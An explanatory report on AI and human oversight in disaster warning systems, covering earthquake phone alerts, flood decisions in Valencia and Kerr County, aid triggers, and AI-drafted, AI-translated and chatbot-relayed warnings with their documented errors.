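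The system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although 10 million people within 158 km of the epicentre could have received one, giving them up to 35 seconds of warning. Half a million people got the quieter "Be Aware" alert. For a second large earthquake later that day, the system sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and almost 4 million "Be Aware" alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. It is unclear how many of them an alert could have saved, since many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

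*Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) shows that phones were capable of giving more warning in the first earthquake. It examines a different system, Earthquake Network, which depends on people installing an app.

Google's researchers then changed their algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake. The new version produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tested the change on the event that had prompted it. Stogaitis also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. That median is a poor guide to accuracy in very large earthquakes, because they are rare.

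Two earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, were a harder test. TechNews' *Android 地震警報系統又立功，委內瑞拉千萬人提前收到警告* (2026) reports that more than 11.4 million users got an alert between a few seconds and two minutes before the most destructive waves. Mousavi, who works at both Google and Harvard, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that videos show phones sounding 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The videos are good evidence that some alerts worked, but they can't show how many people the system missed, because people whose phones stayed silent had no alert to film.

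### False and exaggerated alerts

ShakeAlert sent its first false alert on 4 December 2025, after six years of public operation. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts to take cover from a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, the fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

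A person probably would not have caught the mistake in a few seconds. A real magnitude 5.7 earthquake had struck the same region almost exactly a year earlier, and ShakeAlert (2024) records the first message about it 16.3 seconds after it began. A reviewer who saw five stations reporting another earthquake would have had little reason to doubt them without checking the equipment.

USGS removed the event from its website within moments, but FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that it took about an hour to cancel the alert. Even an immediate cancellation would have reached many people after they had taken cover. Graff reports that operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated. In January 2026, USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false signals and wanted to avoid slowing real alerts.

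In March 2026, USGS's automated detection system reported several more California earthquakes that had not happened, according to SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026). The reported magnitudes were 3.2 to 3.8, normally too small for a phone alert, and no loud alarms went out.

An alert can also be badly wrong about a real earthquake. On 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Sichuan, in south-western China, and the Institute of Care-Life, a laboratory in Chengdu, issued an alert for magnitude 7.7. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reports that the estimate was 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven. Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the panic, but it would also have widened the area without warning by 7 km. In a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake,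 that delay could have left some people with no warning. The institute apologised and promised to investigate, but it also argued that some error is inevitable when software estimates an earthquake's size before the earthquake has finished, as Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports.

### Wildfire cameras, where a minute is affordable

Wildfire detection uses more AI and leaves more time for human review. Fog, dust and low cloud can cause false detections in the software that scans camera images for smoke, so an analyst checks each flagged image, and perhaps a second camera, before telling fire crews.

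Suppose 1,000 cameras each take a picture every minute, and the software wrongly flags one picture in 100,000. That is about 14 false flags a day. Sending a crew to each would be a serious waste, but an analyst can reject them all in a few minutes. If the check takes a minute, the response to a real fire starts a minute later. In an earthquake, the same delay would extend the area that gets no warning 210 km farther from the epicenter.

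The analyst can still make mistakes. If there is one real fire a week in this example, about 99% of the flags are false, and an analyst who has rejected the last hundred may reject the next one too quickly. This is the opposite of automation bias. A service can check for it by counting how many confirmed fires its analysts had first dismissed.

### Oversight before and after the alert

For earthquakes, people decide when to warn long before the event, by choosing the alert thresholds. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, California, set off alerts for more than a million people, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Many in the San Francisco Bay Area felt little or nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the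 minimum for an alert is "weak" shaking, so the alerts were consistent with the system's rules. A higher threshold would spare people such alerts, but more people would get no warning when shaking turned out stronger than first estimated.

Before a system goes live, its developers can replay recorded earthquakes through it, including large ones from other countries, and feed it faulty signals. Once it is running, staff can watch for broken sensors, disconnect them and cancel false alerts. After each event, they can compare the alerts with what happened. ShakeAlert has people review its messages for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more before it passes them on for publication. Google checks its detections against official earthquake catalogues and reports from people who search for news of the shaking.

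AI can help with this review. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini language model to analyse 511 posts on X about the Marmara alerts. Only 35 were negative about the system, and most of those came from people who had expected an alert and got none. But when the researchers checked the model's classifications, they found that most posts it had labelled as reporting an alert after the shaking actually described alerts that never came, an error that a reviewer relying on the model alone would have missed.

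All of this may seem of little use to the people in Türkiye who got no alert in 2023. Google improved its algorithm only after the disaster, and a better simulation cannot help them. Calling this "human oversight" could also hide that nobody was able to stop the error.

A human reviewer would not have helped them either. With only a few seconds and an estimate of magnitude 4.9, a reviewer would have had no better information than the software, and the delay would have left other people without a warning. In the long run, a fast system that improves after each failure is likely to keep more people safe than a slow one that waits for approval.

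This is a good argument against approving each alert, but it does not excuse weak testing or slow disclosure. Google told the BBC that every early warning system struggles with large earthquakes, so the weakness was foreseeable. The company had earlier said that its system "performed well" in 2023, and Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines criticised it for taking more than two years to give a full account. Other warning services cannot learn from a mistake until they know about it. USGS published its preliminary findings on the Nevada alert, a much simpler failure, in less than six weeks.

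## Turning a probability into a decision to warn

Earthquake alert software applies a threshold that people chose in advance. With most floods and storms, officials have time to decide on the day, and they still have to decide even when forecasts become more accurate. To judge whether a 15% chance of flooding is enough to evacuate a district, a mayor has to weigh the expense and disruption of evacuating against the harm it would prevent.

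### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C every time, whether or not the hazard arrives, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If the probability of the hazard is p, doing nothing loses pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, which gives the rule:

Act when p > C ÷ L

If evacuating a riverside district costs 2 million and avoids 20 million in losses, the threshold for evacuating is a 10% chance of flooding. An official who evacuates on ten forecasts of exactly 10% spends 20 million and, on average, avoids a 20 million loss once. No flood follows the other nine evacuations, even though the forecasts were calibrated and the decisions were reasonable.

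Calibration matters most near the probability at which someone has to act. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance when the true chance is 15%. The official follows the rule and does nothing, which loses 3 million on average, when evacuating would have cost 2 million. Over 100 such days, the error costs about 100 million. If the model gave 30% when the true chance was 50%, the error would be larger but would do no harm here, because both figures are above the threshold.

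The same forecast can help one user and harm another. In the earlier example of a river that floods on 10 days in 1,000, a service issued 20 warnings, with 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 2 misses. A formula from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, adds the cost of protection (C) for each hit or false alarm and the loss from an unprotected flood (L) for each miss. The table shows the total cost in millions for two users whose L is 20 million.

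| Strategy | Acting costs 2 million | Acting costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 200 | 200 |
| Follow the warnings | 80 | 240 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 20 | 100 |

The second user would do better to ignore the warnings, because only 40% are correct and this user's threshold is 50%. A probability lets each user apply their own threshold instead of the single one built into a yes-or-no warning. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, concluded that communicating forecasts in a better form could make them more valuable without making them more accurate.

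Waiting for a better forecast also reduces the losses an evacuation can avoid. If evacuating a day ahead avoids 20 million in losses, but evacuating with six hours left avoids only 8 million at the same cost, the probability threshold for evacuating rises from 10% to 25%. Unless the new forecast is much more informative, waiting wastes time that people could have used to leave.

### Deaths, unequal losses and repeated warnings

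In *Predictability and Economic Value*, a paper for ECMWF, Richardson uses the rule to show how the benefit of a forecast varies between users, but acknowledges that the rule has "obvious limitations". Three matter for disaster warnings.

The rule requires a single figure for the loss, and people disagree about how to count deaths. Suppose the evacuation above would also save ten lives if the flood came. Valuing each life at 1 million lowers the threshold from 10% to 6.7%, and valuing it at 10 million lowers it to 1.7%. When the chance of a flood is 1.7%, about 59 in 60 evacuations would turn out unnecessary. Evacuations can also kill people, for instance when hospitals move frail patients, so the cost of evacuating should include those deaths.

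The rule also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. Closing a market costs traders a day's income, while the benefit may go to people who live by the river. The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing 20 million the same as a 1% chance of losing 200 million, although the larger loss could ruin a small town. Officials have personal stakes too. Whatever the forecast, a mayor who expects more blame for a needless evacuation than for a flood nobody could stop will wait too long.

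Finally, the rule treats every warning as a separate event. If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond next time (the cry-wolf effect), that future harm should count as part of C and raise the threshold. If only half of residents respond to a warning, it achieves half as much, but the threshold stays the same.

Forecasters make this trade-off in practice. The US National Weather Service does not send its lowest level of flash flood warning to phones. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), the Austin/San Antonio office had decided to label all its flash flood warnings at a higher level so that they would always reach phones, accepting more interruptions in return for fewer missed alerts.

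### The forecaster and the official

A forecaster judges how likely the hazard is and how severe it could be. An official with the legal authority to give orders decides what people must do, such as leave their homes. Separating the two jobs makes sense because each requires knowledge that people in the other rarely have, such as how far to trust a rainfall forecast or how long it takes to evacuate a nursing home.

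The boundary is less clear in practice, because a forecaster who issues a warning has already decided that the danger justifies one. In Texas, the National Weather Service can send flash flood warnings to phones without any local official's approval. But state law leaves evacuation orders to mayors and *county judges*, the elected heads of county government. The state's emergency agency supports them but cannot take command.

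Local officials can also send their own phone alerts. Hawes (2025), in *Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies*, reports that US emergency managers must decide for themselves whether to do so, and that nothing requires them to learn the federal tool for writing effective messages.

Spain's state weather agency, AEMET, issues colour-coded weather warnings, while regional governments run civil protection. The Valencian regional government was responsible for sending the phone alert, according to the investigating judge quoted in ARA's *The judge considers that the Valencian government could have avoided deaths*.

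In Valencia and in Kerr County, Texas, forecasters had issued warnings and officials still had to act on them. Neither case was an AI failure, and both are the opposite of the situation people often have in mind, in which the decision-maker is the safeguard against a bad forecast.

### Valencia, October 2024

Flash floods on 29 October 2024 killed around 230 people in the province of Valencia. The times below come from a log by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), and two articles in the Catalan newspaper ARA, *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government "knew perfectly well"* (2025) and *The DANA judge*. The exceptions are the times of the red warning's issue and the emergency meeting, which come from Particle.news' summary of the judge's rulings, *Judge Says Late Cecopi Cost Lives, Orders Broadcaster Footage*. *Dana* is the Spanish term for the kind of storm that caused the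 floods.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 7:54 a.m. | Forecasters phone regional civil protection about raising part of the northern coast to orange |
| 9:01 a.m. | AEMET publicises the red warning again |
| 3:00 p.m. | The regional government calls an emergency coordination meeting for 5 p.m. |
| 5:10 p.m. | Emergency calls already show that the Poio ravine is overflowing |
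| 6:30–7:43 p.m. | The regional interior minister cannot reach the regional president while officials discuss a phone alert |
| 8:11 p.m. | The phone alert goes out |

The alert came about twelve and a half hours after the red warning and three hours after the emergency calls. It advised people to avoid travel, although many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. The judge called it "notably late" and said its content was wrong, according to La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025). She concluded that the deaths were avoidable, unlike the damage to property.

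The judge also found that AEMET and the river authority had supplied enough information (ARA's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report*, 2025). AEMET's head of climatology in the region told her a red warning was "very exceptional" and he could not understand why the regional government had asked only for caution on the roads (ARA's *Aemet's head of climatology*). The University of Valencia, by contrast, had suspended classes because of the forecast.

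Officials also failed to share the information with each other. Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que la alcaldesa de València*, reports that the judge found the mayor of Valencia had received no notice meant for alerting residents. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge saw "clear indications" that the former interior minister and her emergencies chief could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre. The judge cited the wording of the alert and their ignorance of their own powers.

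These are an investigating judge's findings, not a verdict, and the inquiry was still open in late October 2026. The former regional president, Carlos Mazón, is not formally a suspect. Pitarch (2026) reports in *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana* that Mazón denies managing the emergency before 8 p.m. and disputes any causal link to the 41 deaths after that hour.

### Kerr County, July 2025

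The flood on the Guadalupe River on 4 July 2025 killed at least 135 people in central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, and at 1:14 a.m. it sent a flash flood warning to phones. The river at Hunt reached flood level at about 3 a.m., 106 minutes after the warning. The service's goal is a lead time of 65 minutes. The river peaked at 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) at 5:10 a.m.

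The forecasters' performance was uneven. The first warning to reach phones in Kerrville, about 15 km downstream, gave only 26 minutes' notice. A river flood warning had covered Kerrville two hours earlier, but the system does not send that type of warning to phones. There were also no river gauges upstream of Hunt on the fork that runs past Camp Mystic, a summer camp where 28 people died.

From about 3:40 a.m., forecasters phoned the county for reports of what was happening. At 4:03, with no answer and no upstream gauge, they used radar and rain gauges to raise the warning to its highest level. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency coordinator at 6:19.

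The coordinator and the county judge testified that they were asleep, the coordinator at home sick and the judge at a house outside Austin (The Texas Tribune, *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep*, 2025). At 4:22 a.m., a volunteer fire chief asked dispatchers to send an alert through the county's own system. A sergeant approved it a minute later, but the alert did not go out for another 40 minutes.

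The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that county officials had effectively disregarded state alerts before the flood and were "substantially absent from duty". Under the county's plan, a flash flood warning called for "High Readiness", which could include notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas. The plan named the fire marshal as the coordinator's substitute, but nobody was standing in that night.

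The coordinator told legislators that the forecasts were "not materially different from past events that did not result in flooding". Even if that is true, it is a weak reason for inaction under the cost-loss rule. When hundreds of lives could be lost and the first step is to keep someone awake, the rule justifies that step even at a very low probability of flooding, so officials should expect no flood on most of the nights they take it.

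The camp's leaders faced a similar decision. After the 1:14 a.m. warning, campers had until about 3 a.m. to walk the short distance to higher ground. But the camp's written plan was for them to stay in their cabins, and its director began an evacuation only after water had reached the guardhouse. Frequent earlier alerts are unlikely to explain the delay. The committees cite the state climatologist's finding that only two flash flood warnings had covered the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025.

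### When a person is the safeguard

Both cases suggest that requiring a human decision does not make a warning system safe. In Kerr County, the people with authority were asleep, and the dispatchers had to wait for approval. In Valencia, officials were meeting, but according to the judge, some did not understand their own powers. A more accurate model might have given Kerrville more time, but it could not have fixed either problem.

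However, others acted well on similar information. In neighbouring Kendall County, the emergency coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m. The forecasters who raised the warning at 4:03 also used their judgement. A warning system should therefore not depend on one person, who may be ill, asleep or out of reach.

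Two disasters are also weak evidence of how often officials get such decisions wrong. Legislatures and courts investigate floods that kill people, not the many nights when an official rightly decides against an evacuation. The forecaster's dilemma therefore applies to officials too. A fair test would compare what officials did with what happened for every forecast above some threshold.

Kerr County has since installed six sirens, but a person must activate them. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that the rules for activating them were still a "work in progress" a year after the flood. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in the county, wanted an automatic system because he thought one in which somebody "has to push the button" would be no good. State law still lets counties appoint emergency coordinators with no formal training, and bills to change this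 failed in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

### Triggers that release aid

A *trigger* is a forecast threshold, agreed in advance, that releases money or starts an action. Aid agencies use triggers for *anticipatory aid*, which reaches people before a disaster. People still make the decision, but months earlier, when they are not under pressure.

To set up a flood trigger, an agency first chooses a river level that would do serious harm, a minimum probability and a lead time. For example, it might act on a 40% chance of a one-in-ten-year flood within five days. It then runs the forecasting model on past years to see how often the trigger would have fired and how many floods it would have missed. It also registers recipients and sets money aside so that payments can start within hours.

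Cash aid has a lower net cost in the rule than the amount sent, because households can use the money even if no flood comes. Suppose an agency sends 2 million, which prevents 5 million in harm if there is a flood. If the agency counts the whole payment as a cost, the threshold is 40%. If the cash is worth 1.5 million to the recipients whether or not a flood comes, the net cost is 0.5 million and the threshold falls to 10%. The agency may still want a higher threshold if its fund can pay only once a year, since a false alarm in June would leave nothing for a flood in August.

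The United Nations tried this approach in Bangladesh in July 2020, using conventional flood forecasts. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna River before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of this result.

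Aid organisations have since used Google's AI river forecasts to time cash payments in Nigeria. The Bangladesh results support paying people early, but they cannot show whether an AI forecast would time the payments better.

The most plausible advantage of AI forecasts is coverage. According to Matias and Brandt, Google's river forecasts cover more than 2 billion people, including people in places without river gauges, where agencies previously had little basis for a trigger. In those places it is also hardest to check whether floods forecast with a 40% probability happen about 40% of the time.

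AI models change often, and a new version may be more accurate overall but give higher probabilities for the same river. An unchanged trigger would then fire more often and could exhaust the fund. An agency should therefore either run the new version on data from past years and reset the threshold before switching, or keep the old version until the season ends.

### Whether people should be able to override a trigger

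The reason to allow an override is that local staff may have information the model lacks, such as that an embankment has already failed or a gauge is broken. Pfeiffer, Dewi and colleagues warn in *Strengthening equitable, impact-based early warning through artificial intelligence* that AI tools can overlook marginalised communities that are poorly represented in the data. They also warn that false AI output may go unnoticed where local services lack the capacity to check it, with possibly fatal consequences. But they describe manual checking of all the data as potentially "a monumental challenge", so an override helps only if somebody has the time and information to use it.

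The case against allowing an override is that it can bring back the delays the trigger was meant to remove. The person in charge may be unreachable, as in Kerr County. A donor may want to save the money, or a politician may want to direct it to supporters. Recipients who cannot rely on the payment are also less able to plan around it.

The cost-loss rule gives the accuracy that vetoes need to save money overall. With a cost of 2 million and an avoidable loss of 20 million, blocking a false alarm saves 2 million, while blocking a payment before a real flood loses a net 18 million. The person must therefore be right more than nine times for every mistake. If the true chance of a flood is 15% each time the trigger fires, someone who vetoed every payment would be right 85% of the time and would look like a good judge of false alarms in most years, but would still lose a net 100 million over 100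 decisions.

For these reasons, the agency should probably treat the two kinds of override differently. Staff could release aid below the threshold when they have evidence of danger, up to a fixed budget. To block a payment, they would have to give a specific reason, such as a faulty gauge, within a short deadline. Otherwise, the money would go out. The agency could record every veto and check whether its staff meet the nine-to-one standard.

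## Warnings written, translated or relayed by AI

Even when an official rightly decides to issue a warning, poor wording, as in Valencia's phone alert, can make it ineffective. Officials now use generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, to draft messages that they then approve, and weather services use it to translate official text. Members of the public also ask chatbots and search engines questions directly, and no official sees the answers first.

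### What a good warning contains

A complete warning names its source, describes the hazard and its possible effects, gives the place and the time, and tells people what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to phones from 2012 to 2022. In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, her written testimony to Congress, Sutton (2025) reports that under 8.5% of alerts from those years had all five elements.

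Lack of space explains part of this. US phone alerts have a limit of either 90 or 360 characters. According to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, 27% of the short alerts named their source, compared with 52% of the long ones. But nearly half of the long alerts didn't name a source, so officials must also leave out information for other reasons.

One reason is haste. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, describe staff juggling several alert systems, each with its own length limits and rules, in the middle of a disaster. Another is jargon. Their example, from a simulated county, reports a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". That alert contains all five elements, so it would pass a checklist, but few residents would know what to do. A plainer version might read:

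> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a gas that can kill. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now. Shut doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. Do not drive away. Stay inside until we send an all-clear.

This takes about 280 characters, so it fits in a long phone alert.

When a warning omits one of the five elements, people tend to look for the missing information before they act, as Sutton, Walpole and colleagues explain in *Content Mapping*. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts built from the Warning Lexicon, a bank of ready-made statements about each hazard and how to respond. People understood these alerts better than ordinary ones, even those with all five elements. The lexicon needs no AI, so an AI drafting tool should have to outperform it.

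### Drafting for an official to approve

The most detailed test of AI drafting so far uses invented messages about real emergencies. For *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 18,000 cases of 13 types, including floods and armed attacks, from US alert archives and a terrorism database. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to turn each case into a timeline and write a message of up to 300 characters for each step, following experts' advice on tone and FEMA's safety instructions. The model also wrote three deliberately flawed versions of every message, with a bad tone, bad instructions or both. For waterlogged ground in western Washington State, the worst version included the phrase "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and a suggestion to soak up the water with towels.

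The result was about 100,000 good messages and 300,000 bad ones. Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the good messages. Five gave wrong advice, and another 38 needed small edits.

Errors as rare as one message in 200 can be hard for a reviewer to catch, because an official who has approved 199 sound drafts in a row may only skim the next. This would be a form of automation bias. The experts' review also did little to test factual accuracy, as Gonella and colleagues acknowledge, and a well-written draft can still name the wrong river. Their example of a good message for western Washington omits both the sending agency and the time, so it would fail Sutton's test.

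The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, its wording overlapped with that of the good messages by 0.44 after training, compared with 0.31 for the best untrained version, but overlap in wording is a weak measure of safety. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on two types of emergency and tested it on a third, with and without FEMA's instructions. A larger language model, acting as judge, chose the messages written with the instructions in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. A warning service should therefore give a drafting tool the official safety advice for the hazard, rather than rely on what the model learned in training.

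They also trained a model to repair bad messages. The judge preferred the repaired version in 94% of comparisons on tone and 85% on instructions. Most of the exceptions on instructions were messages whose advice was already right, so the model seems to have made some sound advice worse.

Both models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so a current model may make fewer errors. Two more basic tests still seem to be missing: comparing AI drafts with messages from the Warning Lexicon, and planting errors in drafts to count how many officials catch. Software can help catch some errors by comparing every place, time and water level in a draft with the forecast behind it, so that the official can concentrate on whether the advice makes sense.

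### Two official graphics that were wrong

Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts think its use is already widespread. If so, much of this use happens without agreed checks.

One case came to light in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama had asked a chatbot to help him draw attention to the local risk, and he published the graphic it made. The graphic showed where a *sting jet*, a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends inside some storms, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the graphic was "not meteorologically accurate". She had heard about it from a meteorologist. Neither the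 name of the county nor the exact error is public.

A human was in the loop, since the manager requested the graphic and published it himself. He apparently lacked the expertise to judge it or a forecast to compare it with. The local Weather Service office would probably have caught the error if he had called. A rule that every hazard map must come from forecast data would probably have prevented it too, because an image generator can draw a danger zone that isn't in any forecast.

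Hudson (2026) reports in *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet* that some of the storm's most destructive winds struck west of its centre, which has raised the question of whether a sting jet occurred. Even if one did, the graphic would at best be right by chance.

Forecasters have made a similar mistake. In the winter of 2025–26, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with invented towns. Mellen, in *'Whata Bod'*, reports that "Orangeotild" had a 10% chance of high winds, while "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts. The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to make the base map. The office posted the forecast on a Saturday and deleted it that Monday, the day the *Washington Post* asked about it.

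In this case, the forecasters knew the weather but did not check the place names on the map. A program could have compared them with an official list in less than a second, and anyone from the area would have spotted the problem. Ordinary mapping software would have avoided it. The agency does not commonly use AI for public material, but does not prohibit it either. According to a retired official, its policy is to label experimental products, but this map had no such label. A label would have warned readers to be careful, but it would not have shown them which towns were real.

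### Translating official text

About 26 million people in the United States have limited English, and a literal translation of a warning may not help them. When a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, the town's only Spanish-language radio station passed on the warning. But the message failed because the English word "warning" has no Spanish equivalent, according to Yoksoulian (2026) of the University of Illinois news bureau.

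The National Weather Service began its AI translation programme in 2021 and later hired LILT, a translation company. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how LILT trained a model on advisories that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had translated by hand. During a nine-month pilot, the model drafted each new translation and a bilingual forecaster corrected it. The system stored the approved sentences for reuse, and the time per translation fell sharply.

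| Product | Before AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

Specialists also looked for words that readers from different countries would all understand. San Juan's forecasters called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, a word that Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise, so the model now uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

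The programme's best-known accuracy figure is LILT's score, which compares the model's suggestions with the forecaster's final wording. It reached 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023, when a forecaster was correcting every translation. For urgent warnings, the service can now publish the model's translation without review. The forecaster then supervises the system ("on the loop") instead of correcting each translation ("in the loop"). LILT does not calculate the score for this automatic mode, so the published figures cover only translations that a forecaster corrected.

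The service checks the automatic translations by *back-translation*. A second model, without the weather training, translates the text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing sentence or a wrong number even to staff who speak only English.

Comparing a back-translation with the original can mislead, however. In one example, the model translated "Tropical Weather Outlook" into Spanish exactly as a human expert had, but the phrase came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The French version differed from the expert's and came back as "Tropical weather forecast". On a measure of meaning from 0 to 1, the Spanish scored 0.72 and the French 0.94. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the scores, which are unreliable for short phrases. The example still shows that back-translation tests whether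 a phrase keeps its meaning when translated back, rather than whether readers will understand it. The literal translation in Saragosa might well have looked perfect when translated back into English. To catch that kind of error, the service has to test messages on people who speak the language.

Readers can rate each translation with a thumbs up or down, and human reviewers correct those with poor ratings. Each translation also carries a notice that it may contain errors and that "the English text is always the authorized version", which protects the agency more than it helps people who cannot read English.

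*Weather Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that only about a quarter of forecast offices, along with the National Hurricane Center, were taking part in the National Weather Service's AI translation program in December 2025. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 offices offered up to 12 languages by 2026. The translations appear mainly on websites. The Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, using fixed Spanish templates instead of AI because phone networks cannot carry some characters. State and local governments, which issue evacuation orders, sent most of their phone alerts only in English from December 2019 to December 2024.

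### When translation stopped

On 1 April 2025, the Weather Service paused its automatic translations because its contract with LILT had lapsed. The agency announced they would resume on 28 April, but a week after that announcement staff were still restoring the last sites. Grist reports that in one week that month, flash floods hit Louisiana, hail and heavy rain struck Oklahoma and Texas, and tornadoes touched down in nine states. Many of the warnings went out only in English. Nobody appears to have estimated whether anyone died as a result.

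Accuracy checks cannot prevent a lapse like this. The fixed Spanish templates for phone alerts did not depend on LILT, so the lapse should not have affected them. This is a good reason to keep a simple backup for the most urgent messages. Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the new contract is worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, and that the agency has limited ability to improve the models. GAO found no measurable performance goals for the project and recommended a new plan, which the agency agreed to write.

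### Chatbots and search answers

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued one for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. That evening, Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, told users that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the center had not cancelled it. The waves had not yet arrived, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., when the center downgraded it to an advisory. At 9:50 p.m., Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) was still telling people to keep away from the coast until the center gave the all-clear.

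Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours could have asked it and made opposite decisions. People also complained about false information in Google's AI search summaries, although at least one critic had added "+ai" to a search to bring up a summary. The tsunami did no major damage, so the errors probably did little harm this time.

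A false all-clear is more dangerous than most false alarms because it can send people back to the beach. Software could have checked this answer, even though no person could have reviewed every one. A chatbot should have to find the cancellation in the issuing agency's live feed before it says a warning is over. If it finds none, it should show the current warning word for word. Google says its search engine now has a dedicated alert feature for the topic, which works on a similar principle.

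Chatbots do better on general advice. In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride asked ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI summaries three questions about a magnitude 4.7 earthquake that shook Malibu, California, in September 2024. The answers were accurate when the question gave the date and magnitude. Advice on what to do in an earthquake was also highly accurate, though it ignored where the user was. But when the researchers asked more vaguely what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", ChatGPT described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that never happened, including damage to the pier. It appears to have drawn on an AI-fabricated article. Claude replied that it did not have enough information. A search of the official earthquake catalogue would have exposed ChatGPT's error.

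This was a small test of older models, and the researchers note that nobody can reproduce the models' exact answers. The results suggest that people can reasonably ask a chatbot how to prepare, but should not rely on one to tell them whether a danger is over.

### One official voice or many channels

These errors strengthen the case for a single official voice, where one authorised body issues the warning and everyone else repeats it. People who get conflicting messages may wait to find out which is right, and a single issuer also makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. Fakes add to the problem. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described many made-up severe weather posts, including viral videos of alarming alerts for a single state. Duggins's *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (2026) reports that, as Isaias approached,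 the emergency manager of Mobile County, Alabama, told residents to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service.

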